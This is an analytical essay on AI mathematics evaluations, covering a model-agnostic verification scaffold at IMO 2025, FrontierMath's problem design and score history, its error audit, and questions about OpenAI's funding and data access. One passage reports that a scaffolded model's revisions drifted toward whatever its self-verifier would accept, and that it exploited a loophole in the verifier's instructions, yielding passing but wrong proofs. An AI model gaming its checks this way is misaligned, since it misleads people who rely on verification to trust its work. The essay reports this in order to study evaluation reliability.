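There is another route to Burnham's conclusion. If someone could get all five proofs out of an ordinary public model, the gold-level systems would have shown little that was not already available. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, claim to have done this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any further training. Their scaffold works as follows:

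1. The model writes a solution under instructions that demand rigour and tell it to admit when it has only a partial result.
2. It reviews and improves its work. The first attempt nearly always uses up Gemini's limit of 32,768 thinking tokens, so this step mostly gives it more room to think.
3. The same model, now acting as verifier, lists critical errors (false statements or broken logic) and gaps in the justification. It can then review the list and drop mistaken complaints.
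4. The model revises the solution in response to the list and sends it back to the verifier.
5. The scaffold accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious faults persist.

In the first published version, Huang and Yang told the model to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry, which uses coordinates and equations, on Problem 2. They maintain that such general hints only shorten the search. This seems doubtful for Problem 1, where reducing n to n − 1 is the main idea of the solution. An Olympiad grader writes in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that adding a few words to a prompt can make these problems much easier. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else and obtained both proofs using more compute. They also report five solutions each with Grok 4 and GPT-5. These results answer most of the worry about hints,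 but they don't say how many runs each proof took, only that they ran the procedure "some number of times".

A bigger problem is that nobody outside the team had verified the claim when Burnham wrote, and the researchers had not registered their method before the contest. They did publish every proof in full so others could check them. They contrast their 85.7% with MathArena's 31.6% for Gemini, but MathArena used blind outside graders and a different amount of computing.

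MathArena independently tested the scaffold by running its published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Gemini scored 57.7% without the scaffold and 94.5% with it, equivalent to third place among 434 contestants. So the scaffold can get much better proofs from an unchanged model.

The scaffold did far worse on harder problems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses its results on 30 difficult Olympiad-style problems that Google researchers assembled. On 28 of them, the scaffold produced a solution that passed its own verifier five times, but most of those solutions were completely wrong. Expert graders gave it 24% overall. Dang and colleagues suspect that repeated revision steers a proof towards whatever the verifier will accept, and they found that the model had exploited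 a loophole in the verifier's instructions.

Their own scaffold takes a doubtful step out of the proof and asks some fresh copies of the model to prove it and others to disprove it. This more than doubled the expert score with the same Gemini model, so the design of the checks matters as well as the amount of computing.

On the same 30 problems, the gold-level version of Deep Think scored 65%. Huang and Yang's scaffold and Deep Think had each reportedly solved five problems at the Olympiad, but their scores on this harder set were far apart. The comparison comes from Google's researchers, who had an interest in their own system, and Deep Think's computing costs are unknown. Still, it supports Burnham's view of the exam and counts against the conclusion that the gold-level model had nothing new. The two systems probably differed substantially in ability, but the 2025 exam was too lopsided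 to show it.

### What Burnham had predicted

Writing for Epoch AI, Burnham published his expectations before the contest, so readers can check whether he changed his standard afterwards. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or produce a clearly creative solution. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but expected it to get there through long, laborious case analyses.

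Taken literally, the 5% event happened, because both models solved Problem 3. Burnham had also written that solving either problem would be at least "a leap forward" in proof writing, but in August he called the result incremental. His defence is that the third problem is normally hard and this one was not. That is reasonable, and it relies on Chen's difficulty rating rather than his own, but he gave it after seeing the result. He had underestimated how quickly language models would learn to write proofs.

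His view on creativity did not change, however. Before the contest he had said that a medal would matter less than how the systems solved the problems, and that even a gold medal might reveal nothing if none of the solved problems required much creativity. The proofs of Problems 1 and 3 required little creativity.

### Five complete proofs

Burnham himself made the best case for taking the result seriously. Each gold-level system submitted one solution per problem, and all five were complete. No program can check an ordinary written proof, but mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. A model that consistently meets that standard has learned something that could matter in other fields where experts recognise good work but can't write a test for it.

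The contrast with the public models supports this argument. They found the main ideas for several of the proofs, but their write-ups often had gaps or relied on invented theorems, even after they chose the best of 32 attempts. On Problem 6, OpenAI's model gave no answer, whereas Gemini in the scaffold gave a false proof. Reliability depends largely on recognizing when a proof has failed, and Huang and Yang's verifier did this poorly on the harder set.

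The evidence is still thin because five problems are a small sample. If a system has a 90% chance of completing each proof, independently, it completes all five 59% of the time. At 70% it does so 17% of the time, and at 55%, 5% of the time. Completing all five is therefore consistent with any reliability above a little over half. Two laboratories reported this result, which strengthens the evidence, but they might not have reported a failure. The number of attempts is also unknown, so the result reflects the reliability of a whole system rather than of a single attempt.

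Olympiad proofs are also unusually easy to judge for work that has no automatic check, because experts agree more readily about them than about work in most fields. Chen, who helped grade Problem 3, reported that the graders had a few tough cases but never had to consider taking one to the final jury meeting.

Later results suggest that the improvement was real and spread quickly. MathArena's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. A panel of AI models graded the proofs, and people reviewed all of them. But MathArena also gave models false statements based on recent research papers, and the models frequently claimed to prove them. An Olympiad can't reveal this fault, because the statements it asks contestants to prove are always true.

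## What does a FrontierMath score measure, and how did scores rise?

A FrontierMath score is the share of problems for which a model submitted exactly the stored answer, using certain tools and a limited amount of computing. FrontierMath improves on the Olympiad as a test of AI by having hundreds of problems instead of six and by using a program to mark them, so nobody has to judge a proof. The drawback is that the program checks only the final answer. Models clearly improved a great deal between November 2024 and September 2026, but some of the rise in scores came from more generous test conditions and from corrections to faulty problems.

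### How mathematicians write the problems and a program marks them

More than 60 mathematicians helped to create the FrontierMath benchmark (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program can check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for mistakes, ambiguity and difficulty. They also checked that someone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. When reviewers rechecked a random sample, they found errors in about one problem in 20, a rate comparable to that of other major machine-learning benchmarks.

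Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had marked AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, looked at some of the research-level problems and had no idea how to solve them. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, thought that without a specialist, the only way to solve them in the near term would be for someone like a graduate student in a related field to work with AI and algebra software.

The main set has three tiers. In the February 2025 version, about 20% of the problems were at undergraduate level (Tier 1), 40% at graduate level (Tier 2) and 40% at research level (Tier 3), according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. Scientific American reports that Elliot Glazer, a mathematician hired by Epoch AI for the project, moved on to a fourth tier after finding that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, which can take experts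 weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI planned to give an award for the best problem at a symposium for the problem writers, based on its originality, its depth and how long the judges expected it to remain unsolved by AI. "Research-level" describes the knowledge and effort a problem demands, and none of these are open problems, because each author has to supply the answer.

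Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* includes the full instructions that models receive. A model can reason at length and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. It submits its answer as a short program with the same time limit. It can use up to one million tokens per problem, and once it has used 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The instructions also ask the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score.

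### A sample problem

Epoch AI has published 12 of the problems. One of the easier ones, reproduced in *Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, is to count the nonzero points, up to scaling, on x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over the field with 5¹⁸ elements.

This field is a finite number system with about 3.8 trillion elements, in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A point is a triple (x, y, z) of these elements other than (0, 0, 0). "Up to scaling" means that multiplying all three coordinates by the same nonzero element gives the same point. A program limited to 30 seconds can't check every triple, so the solver needs some theory. It helps to start with smaller fields of the same family, where the number of elements, q, is 5, 25, 125 and so on.

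1. Suppose x = 0. The equation becomes y³z = 0, so y or z must be zero too. The same happens with the other coordinates, so only three points contain a zero: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).
2. For all other points, scale the triple so that z = 1 and divide the equation by x. This gives u + v + 1 = 0, where u = x²y and v = y³/x. There are q − 2 ways to choose nonzero u and v that satisfy this.
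3. To get back to x and y, note that u³/v = x⁷. If 7 does not divide q − 1, every nonzero number in the field has exactly one seventh root, so each pair (u, v) gives exactly one point. The total is then (q − 2) + 3 = q + 1. This works for 5¹ to 5⁵, but 7 does divide 5¹⁸ − 1, so it doesn't work for the field in the question.
4. The Weil conjectures (which are theorems, despite the name) connect the small fields to the large one. The number of points over the field with 5ⁿ elements is 5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ). The six complex numbers α₁ to α₆ are the same for every n, and their product is 125.
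5. By step 3, the sum in brackets is zero for n = 1 to 5. This is possible only if each of the six numbers satisfies α⁶ = −125. Then α¹⁸ = (−125)³ = −1,953,125.
6. The answer is 5¹⁸ + 1 + 6 × 1,953,125 = 3,814,708,984,376.

The answer is hard to guess, because someone who noticed only the pattern q + 1 in the first five fields would submit 5¹⁸ + 1, which is wrong by more than 11 million. Most of the difficulty is in knowing the Weil conjectures and recognising that they apply, which a specialist would do quickly but many good mathematicians in other areas would not. A solver could also earn the same mark by having a computer count the points in the smallest fields instead of working through the argument in steps 1 to 3.

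### What a correct answer leaves untested

Closed answers make it practical to run hundreds of problems on dozens of models. To make the answers hard to guess, problem writers often turn a result into a long number. In another sample problem, each diagonal of a regular 101-sided polygon is drawn with probability 0.001, and the answer is the expected perimeter of the region containing the centre, multiplied by a billion.

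A FrontierMath problem can require a calculation that is new to mathematics. One public problem is to find the share of prime numbers with a certain property. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*, mathematicians already knew this share was positive if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody had published its value. So a model can't always look up the answer, and some of these problems resemble a routine part of research.

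Even then, someone else has chosen the question and made sure it has a definite answer. The score also can't show whether the model could prove its result or explain the proof clearly enough for a mathematician to follow. In early 2025, a model could be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's own test, yet as far as the author knew, it couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem.

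Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* divides the difficulty of such problems into background knowledge, creativity and execution, the number of steps a solver must carry out without a mistake. Language models already had far more background knowledge than any person, and reasoning models had become good at execution, so creativity was the main remaining obstacle. In an early tally by Glazer, quoted in the article, about 40% of the problems that models had solved were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. He added that most of the Tier 3 solutions and many of the Tier 2 ones relied on heuristic shortcuts. Solving a Tier 3 problem was therefore weak evidence that a model could do the reasoning the problem's author intended.

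### How o3-mini reached its answers

Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) looked at these shortcuts more closely in *Beyond benchmark scores*. They asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 of o3-mini's reasoning traces (its written working), which OpenAI supplied from its own test. Thirteen of the traces ended in a correct answer.

The mathematicians agreed that the model knew a great deal. In about two-thirds of the traces, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant theorems. It often did this even when the problem's author had hidden which technique was needed, so it was not simply recalling solved problems.

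The model's reasoning was much looser than a mathematician's. One reader called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that tried quick experiments to get a feel for the problem. In one trace, it made a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing", and it happened in a substantial minority of the correct solutions.

About three-quarters of the traces contained hallucinations, such as misremembered formulas. Only around 18% of the wrong solutions were nearly right. Several mathematicians thought the model most lacked creativity. One wrote that it tried a few favourite ideas and made no real progress after those ran out. Another compared it to a well-read graduate student who can name many results but hasn't absorbed them.

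This was a small sample from one early-2025 model, so it is weak evidence of how models solve problems in late 2026. But it shows that a model can get the correct answer to a "guess-proof" problem by relying on an unproved guess about the mathematics, even if nobody could guess the number itself.

Stronger models also found shortcuts, though more legitimate ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Looking up papers is allowed, and researchers do it routinely, so the model deserved credit for the solution. But the preprint made the problem a different and probably easier task than the one its author had rated.

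Epoch AI itself interprets FrontierMath scores narrowly. In October 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set new records on both parts of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, interprets the records as progress on short-answer problems that require deep background knowledge and precise calculation. That seems the right way to interpret FrontierMath scores in general.

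### How people did

Epoch AI measured human performance with a competition at MIT in the first half of 2025. About forty people took part, all of them either exceptional undergraduates or people who had or were working towards a doctorate in a relevant field. They formed eight teams and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not ask outsiders for help or use generative AI.

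The human teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, averaging 19%. Together, they solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, or five problems, each of which was also solved by at least one team.

These results are hard to turn into a single human score. No team had experts in all four specialist subjects, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined score of 35% counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it, while o4-mini had one attempt. The competition also had more Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark. Adjusting for that raises the average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, so Epoch AI suggested a human baseline between 30% and 50%. The same adjustment gives o4-mini about 37%, but it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's easier problems were probably easier than usual for their tier, so the adjusted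 human scores are likely too high as well.

The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Human competitors who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite one, and would probably have solved more with a few days. The competition supports the claim that, in spring 2025, a cheap model could match a team of strong mathematicians over one afternoon, but it doesn't show how the model compares with specialists who have the hours or days that the problems normally require.

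### How the scores rose

The first large jump was the hardest to interpret. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored about 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI also reported a higher score for o3-mini (32%) than Epoch AI did (11%).

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI's scores may be higher because it used a better scaffold or more test-time compute, or because it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer wrote that Epoch AI didn't know what the higher scores meant, but was fairly sure the public couldn't get that performance from the model. The two sets of scores describe different systems, so a graph that joins them would show a fall that never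 happened. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems, which is a separate reason for caution.

Later scores come mostly from Epoch AI's own tests. The sources for Tier 4 include Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the first scores on version 2, the corrected set of problems. The final score is from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

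| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Problem set | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – | First version | Epoch AI | Python |
| Dec 2024 | o3, before release | about 25% | – | Early set, probably 180 problems | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 32% | – | Early set, probably 180 problems | OpenAI | Python, OpenAI's scaffold |
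| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | 11% | – | Version 1 | Epoch AI | Standard scaffold |
| Apr 2025 | o3, as released | about 10% | – | Version 1 | Epoch AI | Standard scaffold |
| Jul 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6.3% | Version 1 | Epoch AI | Standard scaffold |
| Oct 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | Version 1 | Epoch AI | By hand in the web app |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Version 1 | Epoch AI | Web app and scaffold, same score |
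| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | Version 1 | Epoch AI | Some technical failures counted as wrong |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | Version 1 | Epoch AI | By hand in the web app |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | Version 1 | Epoch AI | Access before release |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | Version 2 | Epoch AI | Corrected problems |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | Version 2 | Reported by QbitAI | Corrected problems |

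The safest comparisons are between models that Epoch AI tested on the same version of the benchmark, but even these need some care. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models increasingly ran out. In an experiment, GPT-5's score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from 25% to 29% with the larger limit, but part of the difference was probably chance, because the model had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of the problems. The web apps also let models search the internet, which the standard scaffold did not.

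Small differences in Tier 4 scores mean very little. Version 1 tested models on 48 private problems, so each problem was worth about two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro's record of 13% came from solving six problems, one more than Deep Think. It also solved six in a second run, for a total of eight different problems across the two runs.

### How much was within reach in October 2025?

A score from one run doesn't distinguish problems that a model can't solve from those it solves only some of the time. To separate them, Greg Burnham, who had also analysed the Olympiad results, ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 a total of 32 times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the pass@N scores for this experiment, along with 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent:

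| Runs (N) | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

In four independent runs, GPT-5 solved 39% of the problems at least once. It would have solved about 75% if it had a 29% chance on every problem. GPT-5 was reliable on some problems, unreliable on others, and almost never solved the rest. Each doubling of the number of runs raised the share solved at least once by less than the previous doubling, so Burnham expected that share to level off below 50%. As a check, he picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each of them 100 more times, but it solved none of them.

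Such an experiment can't distinguish a problem the model can't solve from one it would solve very rarely. Burnham gives the example of a ten-step solution where the model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. It would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of succeeding once. He would still count that problem as within reach.

He then combined these runs with others that Epoch AI had collected, for a total of 127. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models solved many of the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one that no other model had. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web.

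Burnham's ceiling of 70% was partly guesswork. He estimated that unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add 7 points to the 57%, and allowed another 6 points for all other models. That left 30% of the problems unsolved. He assumed that up to 10% of all problems had errors, and concluded that about 20% were likely out of reach for the models of the time.

He also suggested that a new model scoring 70% would mainly be more reliable if it solved problems that some model had already solved once, but more capable if it solved many for the first time. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro showed a growth in ability in January 2026, when it solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18, but only one of them was new, so the rise from 31% to 38% was almost entirely a gain in reliability.

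Epoch AI had projected that a model would score 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% in June, but by then many of the problems had changed.

### The errors in the benchmark

Epoch AI found the first faults in January 2026, in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. One of the public problems also contained a mistake, and several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

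A much larger review followed in the spring. AI systems helped to flag suspicious problems and people then checked them. On 12 June Epoch AI released version 2 with these changes:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems were 42% of the benchmark. Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical. All models scored higher on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same.

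Epoch AI had thought the benchmark was far more accurate than this. The second reviews had suggested an error rate of one in 20, and Epoch had also estimated a rate of 7% for the original release. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. The automatic marking depended on the stored answers being right, but few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days, and even they may miss a slip in a long calculation.

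An error of this kind usually makes a good solver lose a point, because the program compares a correct answer with a false one. Weak models lose almost nothing, since they would have failed the problem anyway, so the scores of under 2% in November 2024 would have stayed very low on a benchmark without errors. The effect could have been large for the strong models of 2026.

About 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were faulty. If the grading program never accepted an answer to a faulty problem, no model could have scored more than about 57% on version 1. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then mean that it had solved about 87% of the sound problems, the same as Claude Fable 5's score on version 2. In that extreme case, the corrections alone would account for the rise from 50% to 87%.

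The truth is probably less extreme. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of version 1, which under the same assumption would have been nearly every sound problem. More likely, models earned points on some of the faulty ones, for example by guessing what an unclear question meant. On Tier 4, the calculation also leaves room for real progress, since GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would become about 60%, still well below Fable 5's 88%. A proper comparison requires running older models on the corrected problems. Epoch AI has done this for a selection of them, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

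The audit undermined the estimated ceiling more than the rankings. Burnham had assumed a 10% error rate, which he meant to be cautious, but the audit found faults in 128 of the full 300 problems, or about 43%. As of October 2025, no model had ever earned a point on 125 of the 290 private problems. Many of these may be among the faulty ones, though the two groups can't match exactly if models earned points on some faulty problems. GPT-5's curve may have flattened partly because no number of attempts would produce a wrong answer that matched the key.

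The conclusion that 20% of the benchmark was beyond those models therefore no longer has good support, though the audit doesn't show that the models could have solved those problems. Fable 5's 87% can't refute Burnham's estimate, which was about the models of October 2025. Only repeated runs of those older models on version 2 would settle the question. The human scores are also uncertain, because the teams may have lost points on faulty problems. If the competition's problems had errors at the average rate, about ten of the 23 were faulty.

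### The saturation of Tier 4

Two of the 43 Tier 4 problems in version 2 are public, so scores are based on the other 41. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of these (88%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 40 (97.6%). QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. Fourteen months earlier, o4-mini had led with 6.3%.

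A score this high is also some evidence that the corrected answers are right, since a model is unlikely to reach the same wrong 13-digit number as the author. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI systems helped to find the errors, and a mistake they shared with Astra could have survived. Epoch AI had listed no further corrections by 17 November 2026.

The Tier 4 problems were written to resist AI for as long as possible, and Astra's score is hard to explain by shortcuts alone. A model that solves 40 of 41 such problems has the knowledge and accuracy that specialists need for long calculations in many areas of mathematics. The score doesn't measure how often the model could also prove its answers. In the same month, Epoch AI found that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Astra also scored only 3% on *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski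 and Bloom, 2026), a test of 68 open problems that requires the model to supply a proof in Lean.

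## Did OpenAI's funding and data access distort FrontierMath scores?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns its original 300 problems and has the answers to most of them. Epoch AI disclosed none of this when it launched the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems felt misled. The published data rule out large-scale memorisation of the answers, but not smaller effects of the access on OpenAI's scores.

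### How the arrangement became public

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders, and in 2024 OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 problems and contributed technical expertise. Under the agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it in public. Epoch AI asked before the launch on 8 November 2024 but had not received permission by then, so the announcement did not mention OpenAI.

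On 20 December OpenAI announced o3's record score of 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch didn't explain in the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the answers.

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that the problem writers had not known about OpenAI's role. The writers had signed confidentiality agreements, but these covered only the problems, and most of the writers believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, then said that six major contributors had told her they had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of the six were not sure they would have taken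 part had they known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI said in a clarification later that month that many contributors had not known an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that the agreement had not prevented Epoch AI from telling them.

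The contract therefore explains why Epoch AI kept OpenAI's name secret, but Epoch AI was itself at fault for leaving many contributors unaware that any AI company was involved. OpenAI shares the blame for the public silence because it controlled whether Epoch AI could disclose its role, and the public learned of that role only on the day OpenAI announced a record score. The contributors gave their work without knowing who would own it, so their complaint would be just as strong if every score had been fair.

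### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI owns all 300 commissioned problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it can't give the problems or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can therefore run the benchmark in-house as often as it likes, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI to test their models.

The held-out set was supposed to limit this advantage. In a statement added to the launch announcement, Besiroglu and colleagues describe it as 50 randomly chosen problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. OpenAI still receives the problems, so it could in principle hire mathematicians to solve them, although there is no evidence that it has.

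This safeguard did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's apology mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the new set.

OpenAI had also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though outsiders still could not have checked whether OpenAI kept it.

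Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". He wanted to know whether the company had trained on the FrontierMath material directly or indirectly, for example on artificial variations of the problems. Meyer asked OpenAI about this but had not received an answer as of 21 January (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

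Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave a detailed denial, which bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user, reproduces. McAleese said that OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath, on anything derived from or inspired by it, or on any data chosen to target it. McAleese also said that the company had downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and had looked at the results only after choosing which version of o3 to announce. If this is correct, access to the problems can't have improved o3. The denial is specific enough that a whistleblower could contradict it. But it covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has had the problems throughout the development of its later models.

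### Four ways that access could matter

The most obvious worry is that a developer might train a model on the solutions, which the model could then recall without being able to work them out. A held-out set is a good way to detect this, because the model would do better on problems whose solutions the developer had than on the held-out ones. The set has to be large enough to distinguish that difference from chance, and its problems have to be as hard as the others.

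A developer could also use the score to choose between methods, without training on the problems. Suppose it compares 20 versions of a model, each with a 25% chance of solving any of 237 problems. Chance alone would make their scores vary by about three percentage points in either direction, and the best of the 20 would typically score around 30%. On held-out problems, that version's expected score would still be 25%. A held-out set can therefore reveal this kind of luck, but not whether the developer used FrontierMath to find a method that works better on such problems, because that method would raise both scores.

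Knowing the style of the problems could help in a similar way. OpenAI has seen hundreds of them, while other companies have officially seen only the 12 public ones. OpenAI could commission thousands of similar problems for training, with long numerical answers and the same mix of subjects. The model would then really improve on held-out problems too, but the improvement might be narrower than the score suggests. Detecting this would require comparing the model with its competitors on quite different mathematics. Other companies may also see some of the problems, since Epoch AI has to send them to whichever company hosts a model. For data security, Epoch AI tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another company's servers.

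Finally, a developer that can run the test privately can try many settings and publish only the best result, or publish nothing if the result is disappointing. Independent testing helps with this problem, but a held-out set doesn't. OpenAI tested o3 and o3-mini without Epoch AI's involvement and got much higher scores than Epoch AI did later. Differences in test conditions are a more likely cause of this gap than training on the answers. Such training would probably have helped the released o3 too, because Epoch AI tested that model on a set for which OpenAI had most of the answers.

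### Scores with and without access

According to Epoch AI, in the version of the benchmark used until June 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problem statements in Tiers 1 to 3 and 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, which it also commissioned, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20. Tier 4 is therefore a stricter but smaller test.

Epoch AI has published separate results for three OpenAI models on the problems OpenAI can access and those it can't. In Tiers 1 to 3, its percentages correspond to about 123 solved problems that OpenAI can access and about 22 that it can't.

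| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the answers | Solved where it did not | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.22 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. If access made no difference and both groups were equally hard, any 18 problems would be equally likely to be the ones solved. On average, 7.5 of the 18 would be held-out problems. The chance of 11 or more is 3.5%, and adding the splits in the other direction that are at least as unlikely brings the total to 6.8%.

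If OpenAI's models benefited from the answers, they should do worse on the held-out problems, but in Tier 4 all three did better on them. These results are weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the models solved many of the same problems. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that earlier models had solved.

Withholding the answers can't have helped the models, so the held-out Tier 4 problems were most likely easier or had fewer errors. Either difference weakens the test, because it could hide a real benefit from access. Splitting a Google or Anthropic model's scores the same way would test this explanation. If a model whose developer had no access also did much better on those 20 problems, the difference would be due to the problems themselves.

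In Tiers 1 to 3, the set where Epoch AI chose the held-out solutions at random, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. Chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 22% of the time, so it isn't good evidence of a distortion. But with only 53 held-out problems, the test can't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of access runs from about −4 to +25 percentage points. If access caused the whole gap, GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50% would be eight or nine points too high. Its corrected score would still be higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on the same set.

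Across the two sets combined, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 33 of the 73 held-out problems, and it should have solved about 34 if access had made no difference. These totals are close because two opposite gaps cancel out, and at least one of those gaps may be due to differences in difficulty.

The problems that the models failed are better evidence against memorisation. GPT-5.4 Pro failed 21 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose answers OpenAI had, and about 114 of the 237 in Tiers 1 to 3. A model that had memorised the answers would have solved far more. Epoch AI's correction of wrong answers in the benchmark in June 2026 strengthens this argument. A model that had memorised the wrong answers would have earned points for them and lost those points after the correction, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

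These splits all come from the old version of the benchmark. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, so splitting its score could no longer reveal much.

### Competitors without access

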